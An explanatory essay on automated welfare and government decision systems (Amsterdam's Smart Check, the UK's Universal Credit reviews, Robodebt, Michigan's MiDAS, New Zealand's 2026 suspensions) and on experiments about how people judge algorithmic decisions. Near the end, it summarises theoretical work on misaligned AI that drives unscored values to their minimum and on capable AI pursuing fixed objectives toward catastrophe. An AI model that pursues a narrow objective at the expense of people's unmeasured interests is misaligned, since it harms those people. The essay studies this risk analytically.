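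The city had a good answer to part of the objection, because caseworkers already screened every application, and before 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home. Rejecting the model would not free anyone from suspicion, and a more accurate model could have spared some honest people an investigation. The views of a 15-member council also can't show what Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients thought. Some might have preferred a computer to a caseworker who had wrongly suspected them before.

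The council's main objection was to the city using an algorithm to place people under suspicion at all, and the bias tests could not settle that. The tests compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group, so a model that wrongly flagged 300 of every 1,000 people in every group would pass perfectly. If Lind and Tyler were right about why respectful treatment matters, clients may resent being scored even when the scores are accurate and unbiased.

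De Zwart proposed using the technology instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could increase take-up using much of the same data. Its mistakes would do less harm, because someone wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary offer of help rather than a home visit.

### Whether stopping was a success

Smart Check failed as a system for selecting applications. It flagged too many people, found problems no more reliably than caseworkers did and could not meet the city's own standard on bias. The testing worked much better. The city set criteria in advance, tried the model on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were poor. Those results also reached an alderman who was willing to act on them, whereas a manager had held back the brief on the Robodebt pilot.

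Welfare checks were still unfair after the decision, because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Groot Wassink had also required that unintended discrimination be ruled out with certainty, a condition that caseworkers could not have met either. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred.

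The consultation was less successful than the testing. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because of its results, 20 months after the Participation Council had rejected the idea on principle. If the pilot had shown no bias and better accuracy, the city would probably have kept the model despite that objection. Elected councillors had little say either, since they only learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. She thought it still had to debate when profiling is justified, which a bias test could not settle.

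### The UK's test on Universal Credit

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told MPs about a limited live test of a model that selects which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). Like Amsterdam, the department is starting with a limited test and using the model only to choose whom officials check.

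The objective is more openly financial. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, can find underpayments as well as overpayments. But the department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, has told MPs that it initially expected a "1:7 return" from them. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from the department in October, lists the reviews among the measures meant to save a gross £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. Australian officials also judged Robodebt by gross savings.

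The MP had asked how many claims AI models referred for investigation each year, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as sex or race. The department replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures. The reply is consistent with the test described a month later, because a review is not necessarily a fraud investigation, but the MP learned nothing about bias from it.

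Schofield has argued that publishing too much could help fraudsters, as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports. That is a legitimate concern about a model's inputs and threshold, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often the model wrongly selects people from each group. Amsterdam ended its pilot too soon to show whether openness helps people cheat. Another senior official, Neil Couling, promised MPs fairness analyses overseen by staff who do not run the systems.

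The DWP has been more willing to report savings. According to a letter from the department, a model that checks requests for Universal Credit advance payments directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. This figure does not show how many people with genuine requests had to wait while staff reviewed them.

Having staff make the final decision may also leave claimants with fewer rights. Since February 2026, UK law has given people the right to get information about significant decisions that software makes alone and to contest them. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI strongly influences the result. A claimant the model selects might therefore have no right under these rules to learn why.

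A benefit review can harm a claimant whether a person or a model selects the claim. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose first review ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. An independent examiner found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges. The department began another review within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and a further one in November 2026. Her doctor had warned that she was at risk of suicide. "I don't trust them," she said of the Universal Credit service. Nothing in the report suggests that a model selected her. If one had, the first review would probably count as a correct selection, because it found an overpayment. Neither an error rate nor a bias test would measure the harm the reviews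 did to her.

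## Experiments on how people judge automated decisions

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to any use of an algorithm to place welfare applicants under suspicion. Real cases don't isolate that objection, because the software usually comes with staff cuts, new paperwork and wrong decisions. Experimenters can isolate it by describing the same decision to thousands of people, telling some that a person made it and others that a computer did, and comparing their answers.

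### The penalty for a machine's decision

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who, depending on the version, fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, stays in jail until his trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap did not differ significantly between the three versions.

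A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation based on the published standard errors. At that size, a randomly chosen participant who read about a human judge would give a higher rating than one who read about an algorithm roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the decision-maker made no difference.

The preference for humans looks smaller in benefit decisions. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the US and UK. In the British study, participants rated who should decide Universal Credit claims on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the staff, the average answer was 45.4, which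 is 0.16 standard deviations below the midpoint.

Across all the combinations of speed and accuracy, claimants were more sceptical than non-claimants, scoring an average of 5.7 points lower in the UK and 5.9 points lower in a US survey of 987 people. This gap would barely show in a national poll. If one adult in ten claims a benefit, a gap of 5.7 points lowers the national average by less than 0.6 points.

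Dong and colleagues asked some claimants and non-claimants to guess how the other group would answer. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the US. In the UK they overestimated it by 4.2 points, despite being paid a small bonus for each accurate guess. The researchers found no sign that knowing a claimant, or having claimed another benefit, improved the guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers accurately on average, while American claimants guessed 4.8 points too low. An official who has never claimed a benefit could therefore misjudge, in good faith, how claimants will react to a new system.

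The studies also tested how much accuracy people would give up for speed, which is the main promise of automated welfare decisions. Americans accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for a decision one week sooner, and the British accepted 5 points. Staff took eight weeks to decide in the American scenario and four in the British one, so both groups accepted about two extra points of wrongful rejections for each 10% cut in the wait.

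In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, although they are the ones who wait. They also gave accuracy slightly less weight, so a greater fear of wrongful denial does not explain the difference. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

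In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a study from Munich, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed 1,201 people in the UK short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions and analysed the answers of 1,198. Trust in government averaged 3.21 out of 7 after a description of staff doing the work, and 3.71 after a description of AI doing routine tasks and improving the service. This seems to contradict the idea of a machine penalty, but the description of AI also increased people's sense of losing control, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14.

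Other participants read the same benefits, then a paragraph about one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Each risk paragraph raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for human staff. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

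Wuttke and colleagues did not isolate the effect of AI, because they promised benefits from AI that they did not promise from staff. Promising the same improvements from extra staff might have raised trust just as much. The study does show that trust and the sense of control can move in opposite directions, so an agency that asked only about trust would have recorded a success. They call the danger "failure by success", meaning that early gains in efficiency hide risks that people notice later. This is a prediction, because they did not follow anyone over time.

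### Hearings, explanations and human review

Chen and colleagues also varied the procedure. Half of the participants read that John could present his case, which in the algorithm's version meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Half read that the decision followed a flowchart, so that anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision by 0.30. Both raised the algorithm's ratings about as much as the human's.

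Adding these effects together gives the following ratings, compared with a human who holds no hearing and whose reasoning nobody can follow:

| Procedure | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, reasoning unclear | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hearing only | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Clear reasoning only | +0.30 | −0.28 |
| Hearing and clear reasoning | +0.58 | 0 |

People rate an algorithm that offers a hearing and an explanation about as fair as a human who offers neither, so automation with both need not seem less fair if the old office never listened or explained itself. Under Robodebt, however, the Australian government stopped having officers contact people and instead sent debt notices that contained no calculation. By these figures, moving from a human who offers both to an algorithm that offers neither lowers perceived fairness by 1.16 points, and half of that drop comes from the missing hearing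 and explanation.

Chen and colleagues explored why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Doubts about its accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than a feeling that John had no voice, so proof of accuracy might close much of the gap. But people who dislike a decision may rate it lower on every question, which would make accuracy look like the cause when it isn't. The British participants in Dong's study also tended to prefer humans even when the program had the same error rate.

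In a 2023 article, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared explaining a decision with publishing the algorithm behind it, using stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, but the effects were not consistent across the two stories.

The evidence on appeals conflicts. In the UK study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that people could ask for redress if they felt the decision was unfair. These participants believed more strongly that they could appeal, but their preference for humans did not change significantly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, says that telling people about redress slightly increased trust.

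Appeals mattered more in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) than in Dong's study. The survey asked each of 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. Participants may have noticed appeals more because they could see a system with an appeal next to one without, while each person in Dong's study read only one version. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that participants chose a system.

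| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent auditors check for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues used these choices to test whether people value an appeal only because it corrects errors. If so, they should value it far more when errors are common. An appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would help five of every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% rate. But the value people placed on appeals hardly changed with the error rate, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points in either direction. People also did not value human involvement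 more as errors increased.

This supports Lind and Tyler's view that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, but there are other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that an employer with a bad system would run good appeals. They may also have added up a system's good features without working out how they affected one another. Participants slightly preferred a human who decides after the AI makes suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has passed. Only the first human can accept people the AI would reject, yet the preference was no stronger when the AI made more mistakes, which points to the second explanation.

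Applicants valued a human's involvement about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. This could tempt an agency to add an official who signs whatever the software recommends. Wang and colleagues warn that such a reviewer gives applicants nothing they can invoke, and that reviewers often defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check.

### Whether one failure spreads

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments, with 3,724 people, on whether news of one failure changes how people judge a different system. Some participants learned about an error by a government algorithm and then judged another algorithm, while others did the same with officials. People generalised more from the algorithm's failure, and the researchers found that this can make them less inclined to use public services.

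People judge failing machines more harshly than failing people in some respects, but earlier research cited by Longoni and colleagues found less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than at discrimination by a person. Longoni and colleagues argue that distrust spreads from one algorithm to others because people see algorithms as much alike, as they tend to do with members of an outside group. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far an official or an algorithm belonged to the same group as themselves, and the averages were 5.34 out of 7 for officials and 1.86 for algorithms.

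The more similar two algorithms seem, the more a fault in one should make people doubt the other. Suppose Maya thinks 10% of government algorithms are faulty, then reads that the one for disability benefits is. If she thinks faults are unrelated, she should still give the one for unemployment benefits a 10% chance of being faulty. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the two share whatever caused the fault, she should raise her estimate to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%, or 55%.

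Longoni and colleagues consider it an overgeneralisation to distrust one agency's system because another's failed, since agencies develop their systems separately or buy them from different suppliers. But separate systems can fail for the same reason. Australian and Dutch officials used different methods to find debts, and both judged the results by the money recovered. Someone who read about the first system would have had reason to distrust the second. Officials can also share a fault if they all follow the same bad rule, but participants who read about one official's error may have assumed the mistake was that official's own.

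Most of the experiments had about 100 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The overall result is more convincing than any single experiment because of the number of experiments and the range of policy areas they cover. The result also fits Gavin Williamson's promise, after the dispute over the 2020 exam grades, to trust teachers rather than algorithms.

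Distrust may also spread from the software to the government that uses it. In Dong's British study, the less people liked a combination of speed and accuracy, the more they tended to say it would reduce their trust in government (the correlation was 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants). However, people answered both questions about the same program, and they predicted a change in trust rather than experiencing one. The national surveys in Australia and the Netherlands showed no clear lasting loss of trust in government, although they did not ask about software.

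### Visa applicants in Canada

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary resident visas from people abroad. The model can automatically find straightforward applicants eligible, but only officers refuse applications, and they do not see the model's analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official assessment of the model with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

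The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on people's rights as "little to no impact". It describes the model as easy to explain. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised the model's transparency because it is a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. They suggested trying more complex designs, but the department kept the decision tree.

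Applicants saw none of these questions. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from immigration forums, about 5% of which concerned this type of visa. One poster's friend needed a visa for a four-hour layover and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said his assets were insufficient, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users advised applicants to show that they owned property or had a job to return to. People also compared waiting times, and one said they had risen from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and worried that another refusal would harm their later chances.

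Chen's participants gave higher fairness ratings when John could work out how the judge or algorithm had reached its decision. The Canadian department chose a model simple enough for people to work out its decisions, but explained it mainly to reviewers and officials. The model's simplicity does not help applicants contest a refusal or prepare a better application if they do not know how much money is enough.

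The posts are weak evidence about automation itself. Posters rarely mentioned the algorithm, and a vague letter from an officer would have caused the same guesswork without any model. People whose applications went smoothly had little reason to post, although they probably gained most from the automatic approvals. The posts also offer no comparison with applicants from before the system existed. Most posters asked how to satisfy the officials and did not dispute the officials' right to refuse them. Like the Brazilians who reapplied for benefits, they may have had no alternative.

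### From stories to real decisions

The Canadian posts point to a weakness in the experiments, which made sure that participants noticed the algorithm. Real applicants may think mostly about the delay and the result. If so, the studies exaggerate how much people care whether a person or an algorithm decides. They could also understate the harm of an automated refusal, because participants who read about John Smith lost no income themselves. Wang's participants could add an appeal to a system without having to file one, whereas to appeal, Ana, the invented cleaner, would have needed payslips she no longer had.

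Perceived legitimacy also differs from perceived fairness. Wang and colleagues asked about legitimacy separately, and job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at an average of 2.85 out of 5. Their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply.

Attitudes may change as people get used to AI. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020 and 2021, and Dong and colleagues compared AI with human staff in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. The job seekers in the 2026 study still strongly preferred human involvement, and having been evaluated by an AI system before made little systematic difference. This is some evidence that the preference will not fade with experience, but the studies covered different people and different decisions, so they cannot show a trend.

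More experience could also increase distrust. Research summarised by Longoni and colleagues found that people who did not know how well an adviser performed had no preference between a human and an algorithm. After seeing a mistake, they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human, unless the algorithm could learn. The effect of experience would then depend on whether the systems people encounter work well.

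Few studies address these questions for government offices. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4% used survey experiments, and about 8% concerned public administration. The United States accounted for 28.3%, and most of the research covered Western and northern countries.

### Does fair treatment make people comply?

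Chen and colleagues justify studying robot judges partly by the claim that fair treatment makes people more willing to comply, which researchers have also tested on platforms. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged this claim in a 2017 review of research on procedural justice and the law. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated also tend to see the authorities as legitimate and to comply, but found little evidence that fair treatment causes compliance.

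But other things can produce the same correlation. Someone brought up to respect officials may describe an ordinary police stop as fair and also pay every fine, while someone who expects to be cheated may do neither, even if both meet the same polite officer. The survey of rule-breaking Twitter users has this weakness too.

Tom Tyler defended the theory the same year. Random assignment offers a better test than surveys, and David Weisburd and colleagues later used it in a trial at 120 crime hot spots in three American cities. Some of the officers received intensive training in procedural justice. Reported crime was about 14% lower where they worked than where the other officers did, and residents were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

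The trial is good evidence that training officers to treat people fairly can reduce crime, but it does not confirm the proposed mechanism, because residents of the two sets of places did not differ significantly in how legitimate they considered the police. The training may have worked in another way, for example by changing how officers spent their time. The randomised Facebook experiment also found only a small effect.

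The experiments on automated decisions do not show whether hearings make people more compliant, because they measured ratings and stated choices, not whether people later reported their earnings honestly or repaid a debt. If compliance did not improve, an agency that held hearings only for that purpose would have no reason to continue them, even though a person who owed nothing would still need a hearing to show it.

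## Why the unmeasured part is lost, and where the cases differ

The seven cases differ in what officials scored, whether they met the target, and how strong the evidence is that people stopped accepting the decisions.

| Case | What officials or companies scored | Target met? | What people lost | How it came to light | Evidence of lost legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Savings, letters and debts | Letters yes, savings no | Accurate debts, contact with an officer | Recipients, press, court cases, Royal Commission | Strong on legality and among people with false debts, weak nationally |
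| Dutch childcare benefits | Money recovered | Unclear | Whole years of benefit over small errors | Parents, members of parliament, inquiries | Strong on public anger, unclear on trust |
| Indiana | 24 contract indicators | 19 of them | Benefits, a personal caseworker | Complaints, lawsuits, a later economic study | Strong on lost benefits, indirect on acceptance |
| Brazil | Share of claims that software decided | Yes, after the institute lowered it | Benefits, a chance to correct records | Auditors | Indirect, with no survey of claimants |
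| England's exam grades | National grade distribution | Nearly | Grades for a pupil's own work | Pupils, on results day | Strong on the model, weak on lasting trust in Ofqual |
| Content moderation | Posts removed | No fixed target | Innocent posts, usable appeals | Meta's own estimate, appeals | Weak, since users choose what to appeal |
| Amsterdam | Accuracy, equal rates of wrongful flags | No | Little, because the city stopped | A pilot, an advisory council | A clear objection, but from at most 15 people |

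Only England's exam model came close to meeting a demanding target that someone outside the agency had set. Robodebt sent its letters but fell more than A$4 billion short of its savings target, and Amsterdam's model failed the city's own tests. Systems described as meeting their targets have often done well on only one measure, and only for a while.

Officials also differed in how long they took to abandon these systems. Ofqual dropped its model within days of the A-level results. Indiana ended IBM's contract about two years after the system reached its first counties, and averaging under Robodebt lasted more than four years. English pupils all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' estimates, whereas Australian debt letters reached one household at a time and the tribunal did not publish its ruling against averaging. Pupils also had parents and schools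 to complain for them, while many people on benefits have no such help. Both differences probably mattered, but the cases do not show which mattered more.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Most of these agencies scored one part of a job that had several parts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how an employer should pay for such a job. One of their examples was a proposal to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

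In their model, a worker divides her time between tasks. Because she enjoys work up to a point, she will do a certain amount for a fixed wage and divide that time as the employer asks. Once the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, every hour she spends on the unmeasured one costs her money, so she spends all her time on the measured task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

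The result changes if the two tasks help each other. When the measure is perfectly reliable and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder it gets for the worker to do more of one task as she does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as she does more of it. Suppose both values are 10. If the tasks compete for the same hours and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the bonus should be 2. If work on one makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the bonus should be 15.

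Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the theory in private business. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where the buyer can check the quality of the work, and rare in home remodelling, where much of what the owner wants is hard to measure. Among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than independent agents. However, this evidence comes from firms whose customers can go elsewhere.

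Robodebt fits this explanation well, because the department stopped asking employers for pay records once the budget had promised savings. Indiana fits less well, because the contract did measure lateness and IBM was late anyway. The penalty was at most $5,000, so the problem was more a weak incentive than a missing measure.

The theory applies to the people who decide what the software does and how staff use the time it saves, because the software itself earns no bonus and has no attention to divide. In Brazil, staff told auditors that management valued productivity much more than quality.

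### A hundred staff hours

A hypothetical agency has 100 staff hours a week and spends s hours screening files and h hours hearing the people concerned. Screening is worth 10√s points to the public and hearings are worth 10√h, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. Managers report only the value of screening. Each hour of screening also causes a loss of 0.2 points for other agencies, for example through appeals that a tribunal has to hear.

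| Hours screening / hearing | Reported score | Value of hearings | Total | Total after costs to other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 44.7 | 89.4 | 134.2 | 130.2 |
| 50 / 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 | 131.4 |
| 80 / 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 134.2 | 118.2 |
| 100 / 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |

The agency scores highest when it spends all 100 hours on screening and hears nobody. Leaving other agencies aside, the public does best when the agency splits the hours evenly, which gives 70.7 from each task. A manager who chose that split would report a score 29% below the maximum.

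A manager who increases screening from 20 hours to 50 raises both the score and the total, so the score is a useful guide over that range. Beyond 50 hours, the score keeps rising while the total falls, slowly at first and then fast. Cutting the last hour of hearings adds half a point to screening but loses ten points of value. Someone who had watched the policy succeed for years could not tell from the score that it had stopped working.

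Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about machines. In their model, a person values every one of a set of attributes, but the machine's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine must make trade-offs. If it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly to raise an attribute in its objective. This is why hearings fall to zero in the staff-hours example.

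How much the person loses depends on how low the missing attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the loss can exceed any limit if the attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when returns diminish steadily and the value of each attribute does not depend on the others. The agency's hearings cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 41.4 points, not counting the burden on other agencies. Real harm can be much greater, as it was when Dutch officials demanded that parents repay years of benefits.

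Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that ranks online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It eventually drops no matter which two attributes the designers score.

The theorem assumes that the machine pursues its objective to the limit and that nobody changes the objective. Public agencies rarely meet either condition. The law requires some hearings, staff object, and ministers change targets. Amsterdam's officials switched their system off. The theorem therefore shows which way a score pushes an agency, but not how far the agency will go.

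*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's objective to a contract that does not cover every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete too, but laws and shared norms outside the document help fill the gaps. Indiana's Supreme Court, for example, could consider whether the state was reasonably satisfied with IBM's work as well as how many deadlines were missed. A program that pursues a written objective has no such support unless somebody builds it in.

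*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concerns AI much more capable than these systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. The theorem does not cover simple programs backed by state power. Robodebt's averaging rule was very simple, but it did great harm because the department could apply it to hundreds of thousands of people and had the power to seize their tax refunds.

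All of these models assume that the public's goals stay the same while the agency pursues its score. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi dispute this, based on a study of Peru's system for assessing household poverty, summarised in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. They argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it considers deserving. If they are right, officials may come to see their job as whatever the system records and no longer notice what it leaves out.

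### Costs that fall on other agencies

If the agency also counted hearings in its score, it would divide its hours evenly between screening and hearings. The state as a whole would prefer about 36 hours of screening and 64 of hearings, because each hour of screening lowers everyone else's total by 0.2 points, which the agency ignores. The difference is small, with 132.8 points under the state's preferred split and 131.4 under the even one. Leaving out hearings altogether loses over 50 points, so in this example omitting hearings matters far more than ignoring the effect of screening on others.

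A larger spillover would change that, but none of the seven cases includes a measurement of it. Robodebt's refunds and legal bills were visible costs, which fell on the national budget years after the department had reported its debts. The loss of trust is harder to measure. If distrust spreads from one algorithm to others, as Longoni and colleagues found, an agency with an accurate system may lose trust because of another agency's mistakes, though the effect may be small outside experiments.

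### Other explanations for the failures

Illegality alone might explain why Robodebt lost acceptance, but it does not explain the case in England, where Ofqual kept to its published rules and lost public support within days. Illegality can also result from the target. Robodebt's savings plan required far more debts than officers could have checked by the old, lawful method, so the department could not have kept both the plan and the method.

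Plain error explains more. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without human involvement and demanded penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The software worked from incomplete data and could not tell fraud from an innocent mistake. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

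A 93% error rate is enough to explain why people resent a system. Errors on that scale should be easy to find, but it took an audit to find them. The way an agency judges itself helps explain why it keeps sending wrong letters, even if a programming mistake caused the first ones. England is again the exception, because its model failed even though it predicted grades about as consistently as ordinary marking.

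The most serious rival explanation is political will. On this view, politicians wanted to be tough on fraud and knowingly accepted unfair harm to claimants. Gilman argues that American politicians have exaggerated welfare fraud for decades, and that software companies profit from promises of savings. Dutch members of parliament voted for harsh laws after press reports about Bulgarian gangs, and Australian ministers kept to the savings plan through years of complaints. The desire to stop fraud can also be reasonable. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and says organised criminals were behind most benefit fraud of this kind.

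In the Dutch compensation scheme, politicians asked officials to be generous to parents, and officials then stopped checking whether claims were true, although the letters were in a database. Hostility to claimants cannot explain that, or what happened at Ofqual, where staff settled several doubtful points in pupils' favour. Politics explains well why a government picks a particular target, but officials can neglect what the target leaves out even under more sympathetic politicians.

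Austerity matters in some cases. Brazil's institute lost over 40% of its staff in about six years, and Indiana wanted lower costs, but Ofqual was not trying to save money. In the staff-hours example, an agency with 50 hours that splits them evenly produces 50 points from each task, or 100 in total. A fully staffed agency that spends all 100 hours on screening also produces 100. The exact match comes from the invented formula, but the example shows that neglecting hearings can do as much damage as losing half the workforce. Understaffing and neglect also tend to occur together, because a manager who is short of staff will first cut the work that nobody scores.

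### Automation that people accepted

Most of the seven cases are well known because they went wrong, which weakens them as evidence. Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems. Officials judge 900 by a simple count and 100 in some broader way, and 5% of each group lose public acceptance. A researcher who studied only the 50 failures would find that officials had judged 45 of them, or 90%, by a simple count. The count would look like the cause even though it made no difference. The figure of over 60 cancelled projects that Parviainen and colleagues cite has the same limitation, because it leaves out the projects that governments kept.

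Pre-filled tax returns are a good comparison with Robodebt. Tax authorities in Denmark, Sweden and several other countries send people returns already filled in with the pay their employers reported. Australia's tax office also fills in employers' annual figures, the same kind of data that Robodebt used. Annual figures suit tax returns because income tax depends on a year's pay, while the benefits in Robodebt depended on each fortnight's pay. Taxpayers can also see the figures and correct them before the authority calculates what they owe.

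Automatic renewal of Medicaid is closer to the benefit cases. States must first use data they already have, such as wage records, to try to confirm that a person still qualifies. If they can confirm it, coverage continues without a form. If they can't, they must contact the person before ending coverage. Automatic renewal removes the step at which Indiana's automated offices tended to lose poorer people.

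These renewals have gone wrong too. In 2023 the federal government found that about 30 states had run the check on whole families instead of each person. Children who still qualified could lose coverage because a parent had not returned a form. The states had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, most of them children. The states corrected the software and kept using it.

Both kinds of automation could be judged by a simple count, such as the share of renewals that need no form. Brazil's institute used almost the same measure, but its software could deny claims, and each denial raised the score. Software that can only renew coverage raises its score by keeping people insured, though it may keep some who no longer qualify, at the treasury's expense. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured and unmeasured tasks are complements here, because the data check that confirms a person's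 eligibility also spares her the paperwork.

The evidence that people accept these systems as legitimate is weak. Someone who confirms a pre-filled return may not have read it, just as Ana's payment did not show that she accepted her debt. People who keep their insurance have little reason to complain. Both examples are also known for working well, so they may not be typical. Still, they are evidence against the claim that scoring an automated system by volume always destroys its legitimacy. Scoring by volume seems most dangerous where the scored work takes time away from listening to people, and where the person rather than the state bears the consequences of a mistake.

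### New Zealand's suspended payments in 2026

In March 2026 New Zealand began yearly checks on about 330,000 people who receive certain benefits. They must confirm their circumstances, and if they do not reply in time, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) suspends their assistance. The *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* provided for automated decision-making in parts of these reviews. The official aim was to pay people the correct amount, but money was also a motive. MSD's *Regulatory Impact Statement* presents the reviews as support for a savings measure in the 2024 budget concerning rent from boarders.

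Two things went wrong. The law did not protect the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, so 16,270 pensioners and veterans had it affected when they did not complete a check on other assistance. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) accepts that the omission was the ministry's fault. The second problem was that so many people reported changes that staff could not process their replies in time. Because of this backlog, the ministry suspended payments to 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 on supplementary assistance, roughly one suspension for every ten reviews it had carried out by September. The average arrears were NZ$390 for main benefits and NZ$140 for supplementary assistance, although some people had their payments restored before they missed any money.

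MSD blamed its forecast that about a third of those who replied would report a change. About 80% did, so staff had more than twice as many changes to deal with for the same number of replies. Fewer people than expected used the online form, and a fault stopped emails that should have told people they had new letters.

The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) blames the government for passing a complex law under urgency and cutting hundreds of jobs at the ministry. The union represents those workers and has an interest in more hiring, but more staff would probably have shortened the queue. Even without the cuts, a team sized for the forecast would have had 2.4 times as many changes to process as expected, and extra staff could not have closed the gap in the law.

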